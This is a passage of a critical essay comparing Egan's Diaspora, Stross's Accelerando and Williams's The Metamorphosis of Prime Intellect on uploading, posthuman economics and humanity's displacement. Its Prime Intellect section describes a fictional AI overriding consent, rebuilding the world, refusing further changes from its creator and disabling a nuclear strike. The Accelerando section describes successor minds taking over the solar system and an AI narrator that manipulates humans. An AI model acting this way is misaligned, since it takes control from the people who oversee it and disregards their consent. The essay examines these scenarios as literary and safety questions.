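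Long before the burst, Egan shows how exposed the fleshers are. The asteroid in the first chapter might have hit the Earth in three hundred thousand years, and the gleisners deflect it because they can. "One slip of the laser, and the fleshers die in pain!" says Inoshiro cheerfully, before reassuring Yatima that citizens would survive. The fleshers already depend on the goodwill of people who have little to fear from the same accident.

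Egan's own case for leaving the body depends on timescale. In a 2009 interview with David Conyers, he said it might be absurd to imagine people uploading themselves within a hundred years. But it seemed equally absurd that they could flourish for ten thousand years without becoming as robust as uploading would make them, unless they had found something better. He also compared human frailty to living in a violent country without medicine, and said people who had escaped such a place would laugh if asked whether they missed being so vulnerable.

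The argument from timescale is strong as an argument about robustness. Suppose that in any century there is a one per cent chance of a disaster that kills everybody on a planet's surface. People who live only there have about a 37 per cent chance of lasting a hundred centuries, and almost no chance of lasting a thousand. In the long run the survivors will be those who spread out or made copies, whether or not they had better lives. Disaster would therefore skew the sample of people left to observe, much as departures do in the Culture. A visitor in 3015 would meet almost nobody who had chosen to stay biological, but could infer very little from that about whether it had been a good choice.

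The argument also leaves out what a person gives up. Fleshers eat together, raise children slowly and grow old among people doing the same, and somebody who values that life may accept some risk to keep it. Egan's comparison with the violent country depends on frailty being only a hardship. Most people would be glad to be rid of the infections and early deaths, but they might not be glad to give up the shared meals.

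Egan doesn't give the fleshers much room to make this case. In an enthusiastic mailing-list review, *Diaspora by Greg Egan*, Sandberg (1997) notes that only one of the main characters has ever had a biological body. When Carlos Pavón suggested in a 1998 interview that the novel had almost dispensed with flesh-and-blood people, Egan replied that he was trying to be honest about what the future would probably hold. He also said that a novelist has no duty to present every attitude to a subject in one book. Readers who want opposing views can find them in other writers. That is a fair description of what novelists do, but it also means that nobody should read the fleshers' defeat as the outcome of an even contest.

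Critics disagree about how much it matters. Yee finds the characters recognisably human but thinks none of them comes to life. If so, this weakens the portrayal of the polises more than that of the fleshers, since the reader is supposed to see software life from the inside and find it worth living. Egan had told O'Keeffe that the worst mistake would have been to make his characters too much like twentieth-century people. Kara.Reviews, however, thinks the characters' main concern besides survival is how to remain human, and points to their arguments about the merits of flesh and software.

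The bridgers are the best evidence for this more generous reading. Egan makes their colony an attractive community and gives it the most original way of life on Earth before he destroys it. After its destruction, on the later voyage, Orlando's training as a bridger lets him hold the first real conversation with an alien intelligence. Egan thus lets a flesher succeed at something no born citizen had managed, even though he may have plotted the novel to the fleshers' disadvantage.

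### Outlooks and what happened to Inoshiro

Fleshers can die in an afternoon, but citizens face a different danger because they can rewrite themselves. An outlook is software that a citizen runs in their own mind to change what they value and enjoy. Most outlooks are harmless. Early in the novel, Inoshiro persuades Yatima to try one so they can appreciate a work of art. Yatima feels slightly different but says, "I'm still myself. I think," and Inoshiro replies, "Pity."

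Other citizens use the technology more heavily. The Star Puppies stay awake for the whole voyage to the stars and run outlooks that keep them sane and delighted with everything they see. Hermann, who uploaded in the twenty-first century, has changed personality so many times that he claims to be his own great-great-grandchild.

Ellis explains the appeal with the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between desires and desires about desires. A smoker may want a cigarette and also want not to want it. For Frankfurt, people have free will when they can have the will they want to have. Smokers may struggle for years to stop wanting cigarettes, but a citizen with the right outlook could stop at once.

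After the deaths on Earth, Inoshiro does something very like this. Inoshiro, who once joked about fleshers dying in pain, can't bear having watched it happen, and adopts an old outlook that Egan describes as a "hermetically sealed package of beliefs" about the self and the pointlessness of striving. The outlook is self-confirming, so anyone who runs it will never want to stop, and no argument can change their mind. When Yatima suggests that they move to Carter-Zimmerman together, Inoshiro no longer cares about the physical world and won't go. Yatima concludes that this is no longer Inoshiro, but nobody can reverse the change because only Inoshiro could consent to that.

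Ellis argues that Inoshiro used free will to get rid of it and is now less than a full person, and compares the choice to suicide. A defender could answer that people often bind themselves, as when they marry or take religious vows, and that Inoshiro is at least no longer in pain. But someone who takes a vow can come to regret it, and regret is one of the main ways people find out that they have chosen badly. The outlook has removed Inoshiro's ability to regret the choice. Inoshiro's calm is therefore no evidence that the choice was good, because the outlook would have produced it either way.

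Worse, Inoshiro made a permanent decision while grieving, and Konishi protects it as firmly as one made after a century of thought. The founders knew that autonomy would leave some citizens to suffer. Egan writes that citizens who go mad may spend trillions of subjective seconds in pain, too damaged to authorise help or even to choose to die, and each trillion seconds is about 32,000 years. The only safeguard comes before citizenship, when the conceptory stops growing any mind that shows signs of trouble. A waiting period for permanent outlooks might have saved Inoshiro without restricting anyone's freedom for long, but Konishi doesn't have one.

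LoPilato describes a broader retreat after the burst, in which many of Yatima's fellow citizens reprogram themselves to value only pleasure and private pursuits. Egan told Pavón that he wanted to show dangerous extremes in both directions. People who ignore the external world for an abstract life of the mind put themselves at risk, but abstract thinking can also be the key to understanding that world. Yatima leaves for Carter-Zimmerman because the burst has shown that the physical universe can still hurt people who ignore it. The citizens survived this burst, but they don't know why the stars collided so early or whether something worse is coming.

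### The voyage and the ending

The thousand polises that leave the Earth are copies of Carter-Zimmerman sent to different stars, so there are a thousand copies of everyone aboard. Egan treats this as routine. He told Pavón that one reviewer had complained about the lack of philosophical discussion of copying people, and that he saw no point in repeating what he had covered in earlier books.

On a planet the travellers name Orpheus, one set of copies finds a single organism that looks like a floating carpet, a folded sheet of polymer weighing twenty-five thousand tonnes. As it grows, its patterns carry out a computation that nobody designed, which simulates a world with creatures living in it. The people of Carter-Zimmerman had gone to the stars partly to prove that the physical universe deserved attention, but the first alien minds they find live in something very like a polis.

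Elsewhere, the travellers discover a planet where an older species, the Transmuters, has replaced the atoms with heavier isotopes as a message. It warns of a far greater danger than the burst, which can be escaped only by leaving the visible universe. Yatima and Paolo, the son Orlando created after becoming a citizen, follow the Transmuters through one universe after another. They find what the Transmuters left behind but never meet them.

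Paolo then decides he has done what he set out to do, and ends his life. Yatima goes on alone and returns to mathematics, a passion since the early days in Konishi. Citizens there study it in the Truth Mines, a scape that represents all of mathematics as a system of tunnels.

Paolo's choice would make sense to most people in the Culture. A reader who reviewed the book on Worlds Without End found the ending unexpectedly moving, and hoped that death might one day feel like completion. Yatima is more like Banks's QiRia, who studies sound endlessly. Mathematics suits such a person because even the ordinary rules of arithmetic lead to infinitely many theorems, although there is no guarantee that anyone will keep finding them interesting.

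Both have practically unlimited time, and neither has ever had a body. They still want different things at the end, so the difference must come from something other than what they are made of.

### Why nobody in the novel is a god

The Transmuters are far older and more advanced than the travellers, but the travellers still manage to read their message and follow their trail. In a 2009 interview with Russell Blackford, Egan gave a general reason to expect this. He believes that humans have crossed a threshold that puts them on an equal footing, in a certain sense, with any other being that has mastered abstract reasoning.

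The comparison comes from computer science. A machine with a few basic abilities, such as storing a symbol, reading it back and choosing the next step according to what it reads, can imitate any other computer one step at a time. With enough memory and time, it can do any calculation the other can do. Computer scientists call this property Turing completeness, after the mathematician Alan Turing. Egan's example was his 1988 Amiga, a cheap home computer. It could do anything his 2008 iMac could except respond to outside events in real time, if he was willing to swap floppy disks all day.

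Egan suspects that something similar is true of minds and what they can understand. Other beings might think faster or know more, but they would be using the same general-purpose tools. If people met aliens from a billion-year-old culture, he thinks that with patience and "a very large notebook" they could understand whatever the aliens had to say.

If he is right, no mind can have thoughts that a human couldn't follow given enough time. Uploading makes people faster and harder to kill, but neither it nor another billion years of progress would turn them into a higher kind of being. The same belief shapes the plots. In Science Fiction Book Club's *Interview with Karen Burnham* (2021), Burnham, who wrote a book about Egan, says that his posthumans often end up struggling against nature and have to find a way out by understanding it. She adds that Egan enjoyed Vernor Vinge's early stories about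 the Singularity but doesn't find it very convincing as a real event. Egan makes similar assumptions in a later novel, *Incandescence*, whose characters can load new skills from a library but think from moment to moment much as people do now.

The weakest point in the analogy is the step from calculating to understanding. A person with a pencil could work through a chess program line by line and beat a grandmaster without knowing why the moves were good. Turing completeness guarantees that the person can produce the moves, but not that they will ever understand them. Egan could reply that people learn to understand difficult things by working through them in small pieces, as students of mathematics do. But a notebook stores the pieces without increasing how many a person can hold in mind at once, and some ideas may need more than a human can manage. Egan said only that he suspects the analogy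 holds, and it doesn't seem to support a stronger claim.

Even if Egan is right about the threshold, a difference in speed can make the equality worthless in practice. A person carrying out one step a second would need about thirty-two years to match one second's work by a machine that does a billion. A mind that humans could understand in principle could still finish every argument, invention or war before they had understood its first move, and it would still count as a superintelligence. Egan's threshold rules out minds that are beyond understanding, but it allows minds that nobody could keep up with, and he chose not to put any of those in charge of the polises.

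The threshold also benefits some people more than others. Egan's condition of enough patience is realistic for citizens, who have backups, can add to their memories and can spend ten thousand years on a problem, but not for an unenhanced human with eighty years. Egan also made an exception for events in real time, which is what the fleshers faced in Atlanta. With a few months to study, they could have learned enough about neutron stars to check Karpal's result themselves, but they had only four days. A citizen running at full speed would have experienced those four days as almost nine years.

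## Stross's Accelerando: humans, uploads included, outcompeted by their successors

Egan's citizens think faster than anyone with a biological body, and nobody stronger wants the hardware they live on. The uploads in *Accelerando* can also speed themselves up, copy themselves and come back from backups, but they share the solar system with minds that do all of this better and need the same matter to run on. Stross follows the Macx family, and in each generation somebody has a plan for keeping up.

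In the early twenty-first century, Manfred Macx invents things and gives them away by signing his patents over to a foundation. The people he makes rich pay for his hotels and flights. He expects humans to be obsolete as economic units within a couple of decades, and wants to make everybody rich before then. His daughter Amber grows up with half of her brain's processing running on machines outside her skull, and becomes queen of a small state near Jupiter. Her son Sirhan is a historian on Saturn, where he tries to save what he can of the ruined family business.

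### The shrinking human share

Between scenes, Stross inserts bulletins on the state of the solar system, many of which Raymond Arnold collected in 2025 in *Accelerando as a slow reasonably nice takeoff story*. The bulletins measure progress by computing power per gram of planetary matter, in millions of instructions per second (MIPS). The figure passes one MIPS per gram by the fourth decade of the century and reaches about a thousand in the fifth.

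| Decade | The solar system | The people |
|---|---|---|
| Second | Each day's new microprocessors match the brainpower of that day's newborn babies | They still supply most of the thinking |
| Fourth | Machines out-think all human brains together by ten thousand to one | Nearly nine billion, with growth about to reverse |
| Fifth and sixth | Mercury is gone, Venus is breaking up, and companies have become conscious | About ten billion, of whom eight in ten join the change |
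| Eighth | Mars and the Moon are coming apart, and Economics 2.0 has replaced capitalism | About eleven billion, some of them dead by older definitions |
| Ninth | Processors make up more than half of the asteroid belt, and Earth's plants are short of light | Six billion or sixty billion, with a few million on Saturn |

The planets become computronium, matter arranged to compute as efficiently as possible. It orbits the sun in shells nested like Russian dolls, which is why Stross calls the structure a Matrioshka brain. With only about a thousandth of the planetary mass converted, the shells can already do 10⁴² MIPS, compared with 10²⁸ for all human brains together in the fourth decade. People who hadn't changed since then would now account for one part in a hundred trillion of the thinking in the solar system.

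People can join the change without uploading. At what Stross calls the moment of maximum change, software agents surround every mind, and most people have let part of their thinking move into the agents. In a bulletin from the sixth decade, only hundreds of millions of people have uploaded, while billions reject the new technology. The numbers in the bulletins don't quite fit together, perhaps because the chapters first appeared as separate stories. About two billion mostly unmodified people hold out behind walls on Earth. When the civilisation outside stops making sense to them, they think it has collapsed.

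For a while, those who joined flourish as a million human civilisations in a corner of the new machinery, and nobody has to die. They fail because they can't earn a living, and lack of room isn't the first cause of their trouble.

### How Economics 2.0 works

In an ordinary market, people find out what works by trial and error. They start companies, most fail, and the money and workers go elsewhere. The process is wasteful, and it can get stuck on a method that beats every small variation but is much worse than something quite different. Under Economics 2.0, companies and group minds trade optimally with one another, so they avoid such traps and don't need to found businesses and let them fail. Stross never describes the algorithm behind this trading, so readers have to take its superiority on trust.

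Every new member makes the system more useful to the others and leaves outsiders with fewer partners. The Amber who stayed at home joins late, because her husband Sadeq, a theologian, is trying to reconcile the new system with Islamic rules on finance. Their state has lived by buying brainpower and selling energy drawn from the orbital motion of a small moon. It quickly becomes a backwater and fails after a decade or more of decline.

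Money in the new system measures originality, which Sirhan defines as whatever lets one thinker outmanoeuvre another. This puts humans at a disadvantage because they evolved to be cautious, which gave their children the best chance in a stable environment.

The first uploads tried to compensate by copying themselves. Ten copies could do ten times the work, and all could run faster than a person with a body. But employers could hire as many copies as they wanted, so wages fell towards the cost of running one. Sirhan says the uploads found their labour "a permanently deflating commodity". The usual advice to such workers, to invest their savings or retrain, doesn't work here because an unaugmented human can't understand Economics 2.0 well enough to invest in it.

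People can add the abilities they lack through surgery, but the additions break up their minds. A human being has a more or less continuous stream of experience, in which the same person wants something, thinks about it and decides. The surgery replaces that stream with a log of bids and requests passing between separate agents. Sirhan admires the efficiency of the result but says it isn't a conscious human being in any recognisable sense. Even partial upgrades are dangerous, and the cheaper treatments often cause brain disease.

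A person could remain unchanged and let software trade for them, much as a saver who knows nothing about shares pays a fund manager. The best answer available to the novel is that the client couldn't tell a good manager from a thief. A human saver relies on auditors and courts that understand the manager's work. Under Economics 2.0, only another mind of the same kind as the agent could audit it, and that mind would have its own reasons for approving the accounts.

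Stross's companies outgrow the people they act for. In the first chapter, the fragments of Microsoft have automated their legal work. They create subsidiaries and swap ownership so fast that by the time a tax demand arrives, the company that owed the money no longer exists, although the same staff are at the same desks. A company can already own property, sue people and outlive its founders. It needs humans mainly to do its thinking, and by the sixth decade it can do that itself. Stross gives "an attack of self-aware corporations" as the immediate cause of humanity's displacement.

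These companies have absorbed much human behaviour, and some have had ethical rules added. Sirhan still regards them as limited liability companies, with an accounting cycle of an hour compared with a farmer's cycle of a year. They buy up debts and hunt the debtors, and it is a crime to form one on Saturn.

### Amber's crew come home

The crew of Amber's starship, a few dozen uploads, are among the solar system's most advanced inhabitants when they leave. They return about twenty-eight years later, by the clocks at home, and find that they are bankrupt.

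The debt comes from the other Amber, who married Sadeq, had Sirhan and lost everything when their state collapsed. Sirhan is suing for nearly twenty years of child support. The Amber on the ship has never met him, but the law holds copies of a person jointly responsible for one another's debts, a rule courts made to stop people escaping their creditors by dying temporarily. Interest is also calculated by clocks at home, so nobody can shrink a debt by travelling close to the speed of light, which slows time for the traveller. Both rules are sensible, but together they ruin the Amber on the ship, who did nothing to incur the debt.

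Amber can't afford bodies for her crew, and the ship is thirty years out of date. A trust fund that she believes her father set up pays for the bodies. Conscious companies have bought the business debts of her other self and are waiting near Jupiter with warrants and equipment for extracting secrets from her mind. Uploading makes her easier to seize in this economy, because a creditor can take the contents of her mind as an asset.

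Those who stayed fared no better. The other Amber cut away parts of her personality, because her debts legally followed her identity, and finally merged into a commune whose members gave her a new one. Her lover Pierre had deleted his backups and killed himself before the crash. Sadeq had himself frozen at the edge of the solar system to wait for a better age. The travelling Pierre is shocked to learn of his double's suicide, and Sirhan coldly tells him to think of it as natural selection among versions of himself.

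Sirhan hopes to turn the same idea into a business. Clients would run copies of themselves through years of simulated life, see which version learned the most marketable skills, and send that one into the real world. His own parents restarted his childhood again and again in the hope that he would turn out better. The scheme might help people compete with each other, but it wouldn't help them under Economics 2.0, because every version would still be human. Sirhan offers it only as a solution for human-level minds.

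His longer-term plan is to sell history. Humans may have nothing else to offer, so he wants to collect as much of their past as possible before the newer minds want it. A decade later, those minds would have no need to buy memories from humans, because they are reconstructing dead people themselves in huge numbers and sending the used reconstructions to Saturn.

### Pamela's refusal

Pamela, Amber's mother, has none of these problems. She is over eighty, walks with a cane, and has come to Saturn frozen in a container. She tells Sirhan she refuses treatment because growing old is natural, and because the old have a duty to make way for the young and not use up what the young need. She adds that someone whose hopes and friendships are in ruins might as well have a body to match. She also half believes in God, and she thinks the universe may be a simulation, in which case death will be "like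 waking up as someone bigger".

Manfred's second wife, Annette, thinks Pamela is ageing on purpose to make her family feel guilty. Pamela eventually admits this and calls it stupid. Her refusal is therefore poor evidence that an ordinary lifespan is satisfying in such a world, although her arguments may still be good. Her argument about resources is at least consistent, because she points out that uploads use storage and that it will run out.

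Pamela's death is the most effective act by any unenhanced person in the novel. When the companies' bailiffs arrive and threaten to destroy the city, they demand the family's cat, Aineko, which they suspect of guarding hidden accounts. Pamela takes the cat's old body, which now houses an alien that Amber brought home from the stars, and flies off in a Mercury capsule from the city's museum. The alien is a living financial fraud, something like a pyramid scheme, that infects systems such as Economics 2.0. Pamela hands over the body and dies in an explosion above the clouds. Aineko, who has moved into an ape, expects the markets to boom and crash within twelve hours.

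Everybody else in the family has died, split or changed species at least once, and they find it hard to take in that Pamela is gone. Amber asks whom she will rebel against now. But Pamela's success depends on a weapon that no human could have made, and the respite is short. By the ninth decade, an arms race has forced Economics 2.0 to mutate into something humans understand even less.

### Vile Offspring, resimulated dead and an election

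Pamela also gives the harshest account of how the inner system treated people. Enthusiasts had called the posthumans "mind children", but she thinks they were more like vile offspring. She says they first crowded people of little economic value into a ghetto with limited resources, then decided that those resources weren't worth spending on them. Amber doesn't believe her. Pamela has spent decades blaming her former husband for the posthuman future, so she is hardly impartial, but Sirhan's calmer account of worthless labour supports a similar conclusion.

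Later generations are less openly hostile and much stranger. Stross compares humans trying to follow events in the inner solar system to tapeworms trying to follow a conversation between their hosts. A tapeworm has about a thousand neurons and a human has about a hundred billion. The comparison suggests that the successors could harm humans without malice, since people seldom think about what their plans will do to a tapeworm.

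Arnold points out that it is unclear whether the Vile Offspring are conscious. This affects how bad the outcome is. If they are conscious and their lives go well, humanity has lost its place to successors who may be worth having. If they aren't, the planets have been used up on a process that nobody experiences.

Nobody on Saturn knows why these minds resimulate the dead. The leaflet for new arrivals suggests historical research, entertainment, revenge or some kind of economic forgery. In a comment under Arnold's post, Stross described the flood of copies as a denial-of-service attack on humanity. Such an attack sends a computer so many requests that it can't do its normal work. The refugees have to house and educate every arrival, and the arrivals can become citizens and vote.

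The refuge consists of cities that float on balloons of hot hydrogen in Saturn's upper atmosphere, where gravity is a little stronger than on Earth. They may one day cover nearly a hundred times Earth's surface area. Food, housing and basic clothes are free. The leaflet calls the society richer than any the newcomers have heard of, but "a poverty-stricken backwater" compared with its neighbours. It warns them not to sign contracts with anyone who uses Economics 2.0 and tells them that they probably have no employable skills.

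People who remain roughly human on Saturn live well by any earlier standard, but only until somebody stronger wants the planet. Amber runs for the assembly on a promise to declare an emergency and build a starship for everyone. She thinks they have at most a billion seconds, or about thirty-two years, before the Vile Offspring come for them. She plans to canvass the whole electorate at once by sending out partial copies of herself in different outfits. Annette advises her to look conservative for the resimulated, her hardest audience, many of whom remember the nineteenth century and are still adjusting to being alive.

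The final chapter takes place long afterwards. Humans have settled around brown dwarfs, dim objects too small to shine like stars. In roughly three centuries they have strip-mined the cold planets there and built artificial worlds. They travel through wormholes, shortcuts in space taken from an older alien network. One settlement, New Japan, is based on old films and cartoons because its designers knew the original only from recordings. People still live in families and tribes, though a kilogram of wallpaper may hold hundreds of their uploaded ancestors. Stross writes that their grandparents would mostly recognise them.

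Matrioshka brains around the bright stars have burned out one after another. Amber's crew had already found the remains of such a civilisation on their voyage and concluded that a system like Economics 2.0 eventually consumes the conscious minds that built it, so even the posthumans who displaced humanity may not last. "There are, it would seem, advantages to not being too intelligent", Stross writes. The humans living in the dark, away from those stars, have survived because they are too poor and too far away to interest anyone.

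### Why Stross and Arnold read it differently

Arnold chose *Accelerando* as the best available picture of a future in which AI advances over decades, no one mind takes control, and a balance of power and good defences keep something like an economy going. He thinks people who expect this future tend to imagine only its early years, when events still make sense to humans. The novel continues long after that. The story seems to him more optimistic than is realistic, but about as optimistic as such a future could plausibly be without a powerful friendly AI that sets permanent safeguards.

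Stross replied in the comments under the same post that Arnold had missed the point of the ending. The narrator is Aineko, an AI that looks like a pet because humans are easier to manipulate that way. The survivors in the last chapter "aren't even themselves" but simulations that Aineko runs for its own purposes, and most of humanity is dead by the previous chapter. Writing as cstross on Hacker News, he added that what remains of the species exists in the memory of "something arguably not alive", and told readers never to let anyone call the book techno-optimistic.

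Part of the disagreement is about what happens in the book. Arnold took the settlements around the brown dwarfs to be real, and acknowledged to Stross that he had either missed the twist or forgotten it. Stross's comment, twenty years after publication, is good evidence of what he meant, but an attentive reader can evidently finish the book without seeing the twist.

Arnold and Stross also judge the story by different standards. Arnold compares it with futures in which a superintelligence kills everyone, so a few centuries of recognisable human life look generous to him. Stross wrote it as a story about a species that loses, and objects when readers treat its future as desirable. Their forecasts are fairly close, though. Arnold says in his postscript that he doesn't believe humans would survive as they do in the book, because a single expanding power would be enough to claim the brown dwarfs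 as well.

Stross explains that the successor minds stay near the sun because leaving would mean long delays. A mind that thinks a million times faster than a person would experience a seven-year trip to the nearest brown dwarf as seven million years, and its economy would have changed beyond recognition by the time it arrived. Near the sun, communication is quick. A commenter on Arnold's post replied that even very impatient traders could profit from distant resources by buying a claim and reselling it a moment later, with the claim changing hands until the ship arrives. Each trader would have to look only slightly ahead. Arnold wondered why no mind leaves out of pride, preferring to rule an empty system rather than live in the slums of a crowded one. A single mind that left could threaten the refuge around the brown dwarfs, which makes the refuge's survival one of the least convincing parts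 of the plot.

Stross's claim that humanity is extinct also depends on the assumption about uploads. Egan's citizens are simulations too, and few readers of *Diaspora* would call them extinct. If Aineko's simulations are conscious, people still exist at the end of *Accelerando*, though they may be only reconstructions of the originals. Their situation is grim mainly because a machine that doesn't care about their interests decides whether they continue to exist.

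### Could property or the law have saved people?

Economic competition explains why humans in the novel can't find work, but not by itself why they lose what they own. Humanity starts the century owning everything, and a retired landlord can live comfortably on rent without being able to do any modern job.

Humans would have needed to keep only a tiny share of the computing in the shells around the sun. One trillionth of it would come to a hundred times the thinking power of all human brains in the fourth decade. If people had held even that share and others had respected their claim to it, they could have lost every contest for work and still been rich, so Manfred's hope of making everybody rich before they became obsolete was reasonable.

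Economists sometimes argue that people would also keep their jobs. A lawyer who types faster than any secretary still gains by hiring one, because typing takes time away from legal work. Humans could likewise do the work where machines' advantage is smallest. The argument shows that both sides can gain from trade, but it doesn't guarantee that humans would earn enough to live on. An upload has to pay for the processors it runs on, and a posthuman that can earn more with the same processors will outbid it for them. The lawyer, by contrast, isn't competing with the secretary for food. Ownership therefore matters more to uploads than to anyone else in the book, because their competitors want the processors that keep them alive.

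Stross shows several ways owners can lose their property, one of which is making bad bargains. Someone dealing with far cleverer traders may sign away everything through a series of voluntary agreements that each look attractive. A society could guard against this by giving everybody a share that they can't sell or borrow against, and the leaflet's advice about contracts is a weak version of that idea.

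Sirhan remarks that nobody near Saturn bothers to break the law, because it is easier to buy a legal system, adjust it and obey it. A property right there protects its owner only as far as a court upholds it, and the strongest party chooses the court. When the bailiffs reach Saturn, they carry papers authorising their actions, but they also threaten to blow up the city.

The strong can also simply take things. Whether competition forces them to depends on how much they would lose by holding back, and Earth is a good test case. The shells around the sun at first have a gap in the plane of the planets, so sunlight still reaches Earth, but by the ninth decade the planet's plants are dying in the dark. Earth catches less than a billionth of the sun's light. Even a permanent gap all the way round, wide enough to leave the sun in full view, would reduce the energy the shells collect by only about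 one per cent. Rivals seldom ruin one another over so small a margin, so the darkness looks more like a result of indifference than of necessity.

Earth's rock is more tempting. Earth makes up only about 0.3 per cent of Stross's figure for the total mass of the planets, but most of the rest is in the giant planets, which will take centuries or longer to dismantle. Earth is about half the mass of the rocky inner planets. Sparing it would therefore be a large sacrifice for a group in a hurry but a negligible one for a group prepared to wait, so competition endangers Earth mostly by making everybody hurry.

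### What an agreement or a ruler would change

If all the posthumans agreed to leave Earth alone, and each could trust the others to keep the agreement, none would fall behind by doing so and they would have no need to hurry. They would also have a selfish reason to agree, because the groups that displaced humanity face displacement themselves, and a rule that protects weaker minds from stronger ones would one day protect them.

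But the parties keep changing into something else. By the ninth decade only the name of Economics 2.0 survives, as a label humans use for dealings they don't understand. A promise made by one generation would have to bind minds that didn't exist when it was made. The founders of Konishi solved a similar problem by building their rule about consent into the deepest level of the polis, and the makers of the first posthumans might have done the same. They would have had to do it early, because machines go from supplying half of the new thinking power to outweighing humanity by ten thousand to one in about twenty years, and after that people have very little to bargain with. Nobody stops the process during those years because every step makes most people richer and healthier. Research on gradual disempowerment, the loss of human influence without any sudden takeover, describes a similar danger.

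Even a perfect agreement about property would not limit the population. Arnold notes that nothing in the novel restricts reproduction, and that once all the matter has an owner, a growing population must fall back to bare subsistence. Uploads could get there quickly. On Stross's figures, the shells' 10⁴² MIPS could run about a trillion trillion human minds. If ten billion uploads each made one copy a year, and their copies did the same, they would fill that capacity in forty-seven years. Even without the Vile Offspring, the few who copied themselves most eagerly would soon outnumber everyone else, and their descendants would have barely enough processing power to live on.

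The alternative Arnold mentions, a friendly AI with permanent safeguards, would be a benevolent ruler that could enforce limits on both copying and conquest. The Culture has something close to this, since its Minds could crowd out their human neighbours within a few years but don't want to. Nothing in Economics 2.0 would give the Vile Offspring such a preference. Somebody would have had to build it in before the race began, and get it right, because people couldn't correct a ruler strong enough to restrain every other mind.

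The refugees on Saturn do have a superintelligent protector, the AI Aineko, which serves as the city's executive. Aineko prefers the company of human-level minds, and its official purpose is to defend them against outside attack.

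## Two stories in which a helpful AI uploads everyone

In *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* and Iceman's *Friendship Is Optimal*, a well-meaning programmer gives a machine a reason to care about people early on, which nobody did for the strongest minds in *Accelerando*. Humanity ends up in software in both stories, even though Celest-A.I., the machine in *Friendship Is Optimal*, is allowed to upload only people who agree to it.

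### From a stopped heart to a simulated universe

In Williams's novel, Lawrence builds Prime Intellect to obey the Three Laws of Robotics from Isaac Asimov's robot stories. Under the First Law, a robot may not harm a human or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. The Second Law requires it to obey humans and the Third requires it to protect itself, but the First overrides both. Because the First Law covers inaction, Prime Intellect can't comply by doing nothing and must keep working to prevent harm for as long as anyone is in danger.

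At first the rule works well. In Williams's story, a gunman fires at Lawrence's monitor in a television studio, and Prime Intellect then refuses to take part in any more live appearances that might expose Lawrence to a sniper. When Lawrence threatens to order it to appear, it replies that it can't obey. Lawrence is annoyed but also proud.

Prime Intellect runs on chips that signal to one another faster than light, and it soon learns to move matter with the same effect. Lawrence sees how much power this gives it and hurriedly tries to add rules about consent. The machine agrees to count altering people without their permission as harm, along with reading their minds to predict what they will do. It rejects a further rule against using technology on a person's surroundings without permission, because that would stop it from helping the patients in a hospital less than two kilometres away, as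 the First Law requires.

In that hospital Caroline, who is 106 and riddled with cancer, has just received an overdose of morphine. Prime Intellect squeezes her heart from a distance until it can restart the nerves, then removes the morphine molecule by molecule, and then the tumours. Nobody has given permission. The new rule about altering people doesn't prevent this, apparently because Lawrence classed breaking it as "severity two", and only directly causing a death is severity one. The machine therefore weighs a lack of consent against other harms, and it counts death as worse.

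Prime Intellect builds more processing power to keep Caroline alive while it works out what else is wrong with her. It uses the extra power to read a medical encyclopaedia and learns that her underlying problem is old age, which will kill everyone else too. It also makes a general's pistol vanish as he pulls the trigger, and replaces the world's radioactive material with harmless atoms because it sees no good reason for nuclear weapons to exist. Eventually it concludes that it can protect people more reliably if they and their surroundings exist as information under its control. It rebuilds the universe in that form, an event the characters call the Change, and everybody wakes up in Cyberspace.

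Most doctors would approve of the first few steps, but the First Law sets no stopping point, because a body in the physical universe is always at some risk. A rule that let people refuse help would still have allowed the machine to save Caroline, who was unconscious, but not to move billions of people who were awake and could have been asked.

Before any of this happens, Lawrence considers cutting the power, but he can't bring himself to kill what he has made. When the military orders a nuclear strike a little later, the bombs no longer work.

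### Why Caroline dies for sport

Almost six hundred years after the Change, trillions of people live in Cyberspace. Caroline, young and healthy again, spends much of her time as a Death Jockey. Death Jockeys compete at dying in painful and inventive ways, and Prime Intellect brings them back every time.

The sport depends on a contract in which the player tells Prime Intellect in advance not to intervene, even if the player later begs it to. Prime Intellect accepts this as a Second Law order, but only barely. Without the contract, it would stop the ordeal at the first sign of distress.

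Caroline is the undisputed champion, and Williams writes that she values the title as "a real accomplishment". She is also known for being the thirty-seventh oldest person alive, which she owes to luck, and for being the only person in Cyberspace who has ever been dead for any length of time. She did that by letting rabies destroy so much of her nervous system that the machine needed fifty-six hours to restore her, a trick that nobody can repeat. The title, however, has to be defended. It impresses people because few can bear what Caroline can, whereas a palace impresses nobody because anyone in Cyberspace can have one by asking.

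She is also angry, and when she learns that Prime Intellect shut down hundreds of inhabited worlds at the time of the Change, she sets out to confront Lawrence, who lives alone on an artificial planet designed to keep visitors away. In two centuries only eight people have reached him, all by solving the puzzle of how to repair a damaged spaceship. Caroline instead welds the ship's empty cylinders into an outrigger canoe, which takes most of her first eighty-six days, and then rows and sails six thousand kilometres in another hundred and eighty-six.

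Soon afterwards she tells Prime Intellect that a human being needs something to fight or work for, and that since the Change there has been nothing to do but mark time. This is a strange complaint from someone who has just spent nine months working hard for something she badly wanted, with a real chance of failing. Her best reply is that the obstacles were artificial and that she would have survived failure. Both points are true, but they also apply to marathons, which people still choose to run.

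### How the ending reverses the Change

Lawrence can still inspect Prime Intellect's reasoning, but the machine no longer lets him alter it. He shows Caroline how it decides. For any possible action, it divides the harm from acting by the harm from not acting, and if the result is below one, it has to act.

The figure for reversing the Change was once thirty-seven, meaning that a reversal would do thirty-seven times as much harm as leaving things alone. It has been falling for centuries, partly because people have become so strange. Some have turned into animals or given up bodies. Others had Prime Intellect stimulate different brain cells until they found the ones that produce pleasure, and now they do nothing but stimulate those. Caroline drove her former nurse, AnneMarie Davis, to do this with a contract that had no time limit. Davis's collapse alone cut the figure from thirty-seven to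 about twelve.

Such people matter to the calculation because Prime Intellect has no firm definition of a human. Lawrence thinks it defines a human by history, as something that starts out as a body and becomes a mind that keeps wanting things from the machine. Prime Intellect can't be sure that AnneMarie still qualifies. If she doesn't, then by its own standards it has let her die. When Caroline realises this, she starts talking to it.

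| What Caroline or Lawrence tells the machine | Harm of reversing the Change, divided by harm of leaving it |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 4.6 |
| Caroline has not considered herself human since the Change | 3.8 |
| It is probably too late for people like AnneMarie | 3.2 |
| Nobody comes back from endless pleasure, and the machine must help anyone who asks for it | 2.8 |
| Given enough time, everybody will end up there | 1.4 |
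| The Change will therefore cause more deaths than it prevented | 1.12 |
| Lawrence agrees with Caroline | 1.002 |
| Lawrence asks the machine to find the pleasure centres in his own brain | 0.999 |

Cyberspace then comes apart. Lawrence and Caroline find themselves in an empty world without the machine's help, apparently mortal, and start a family there.

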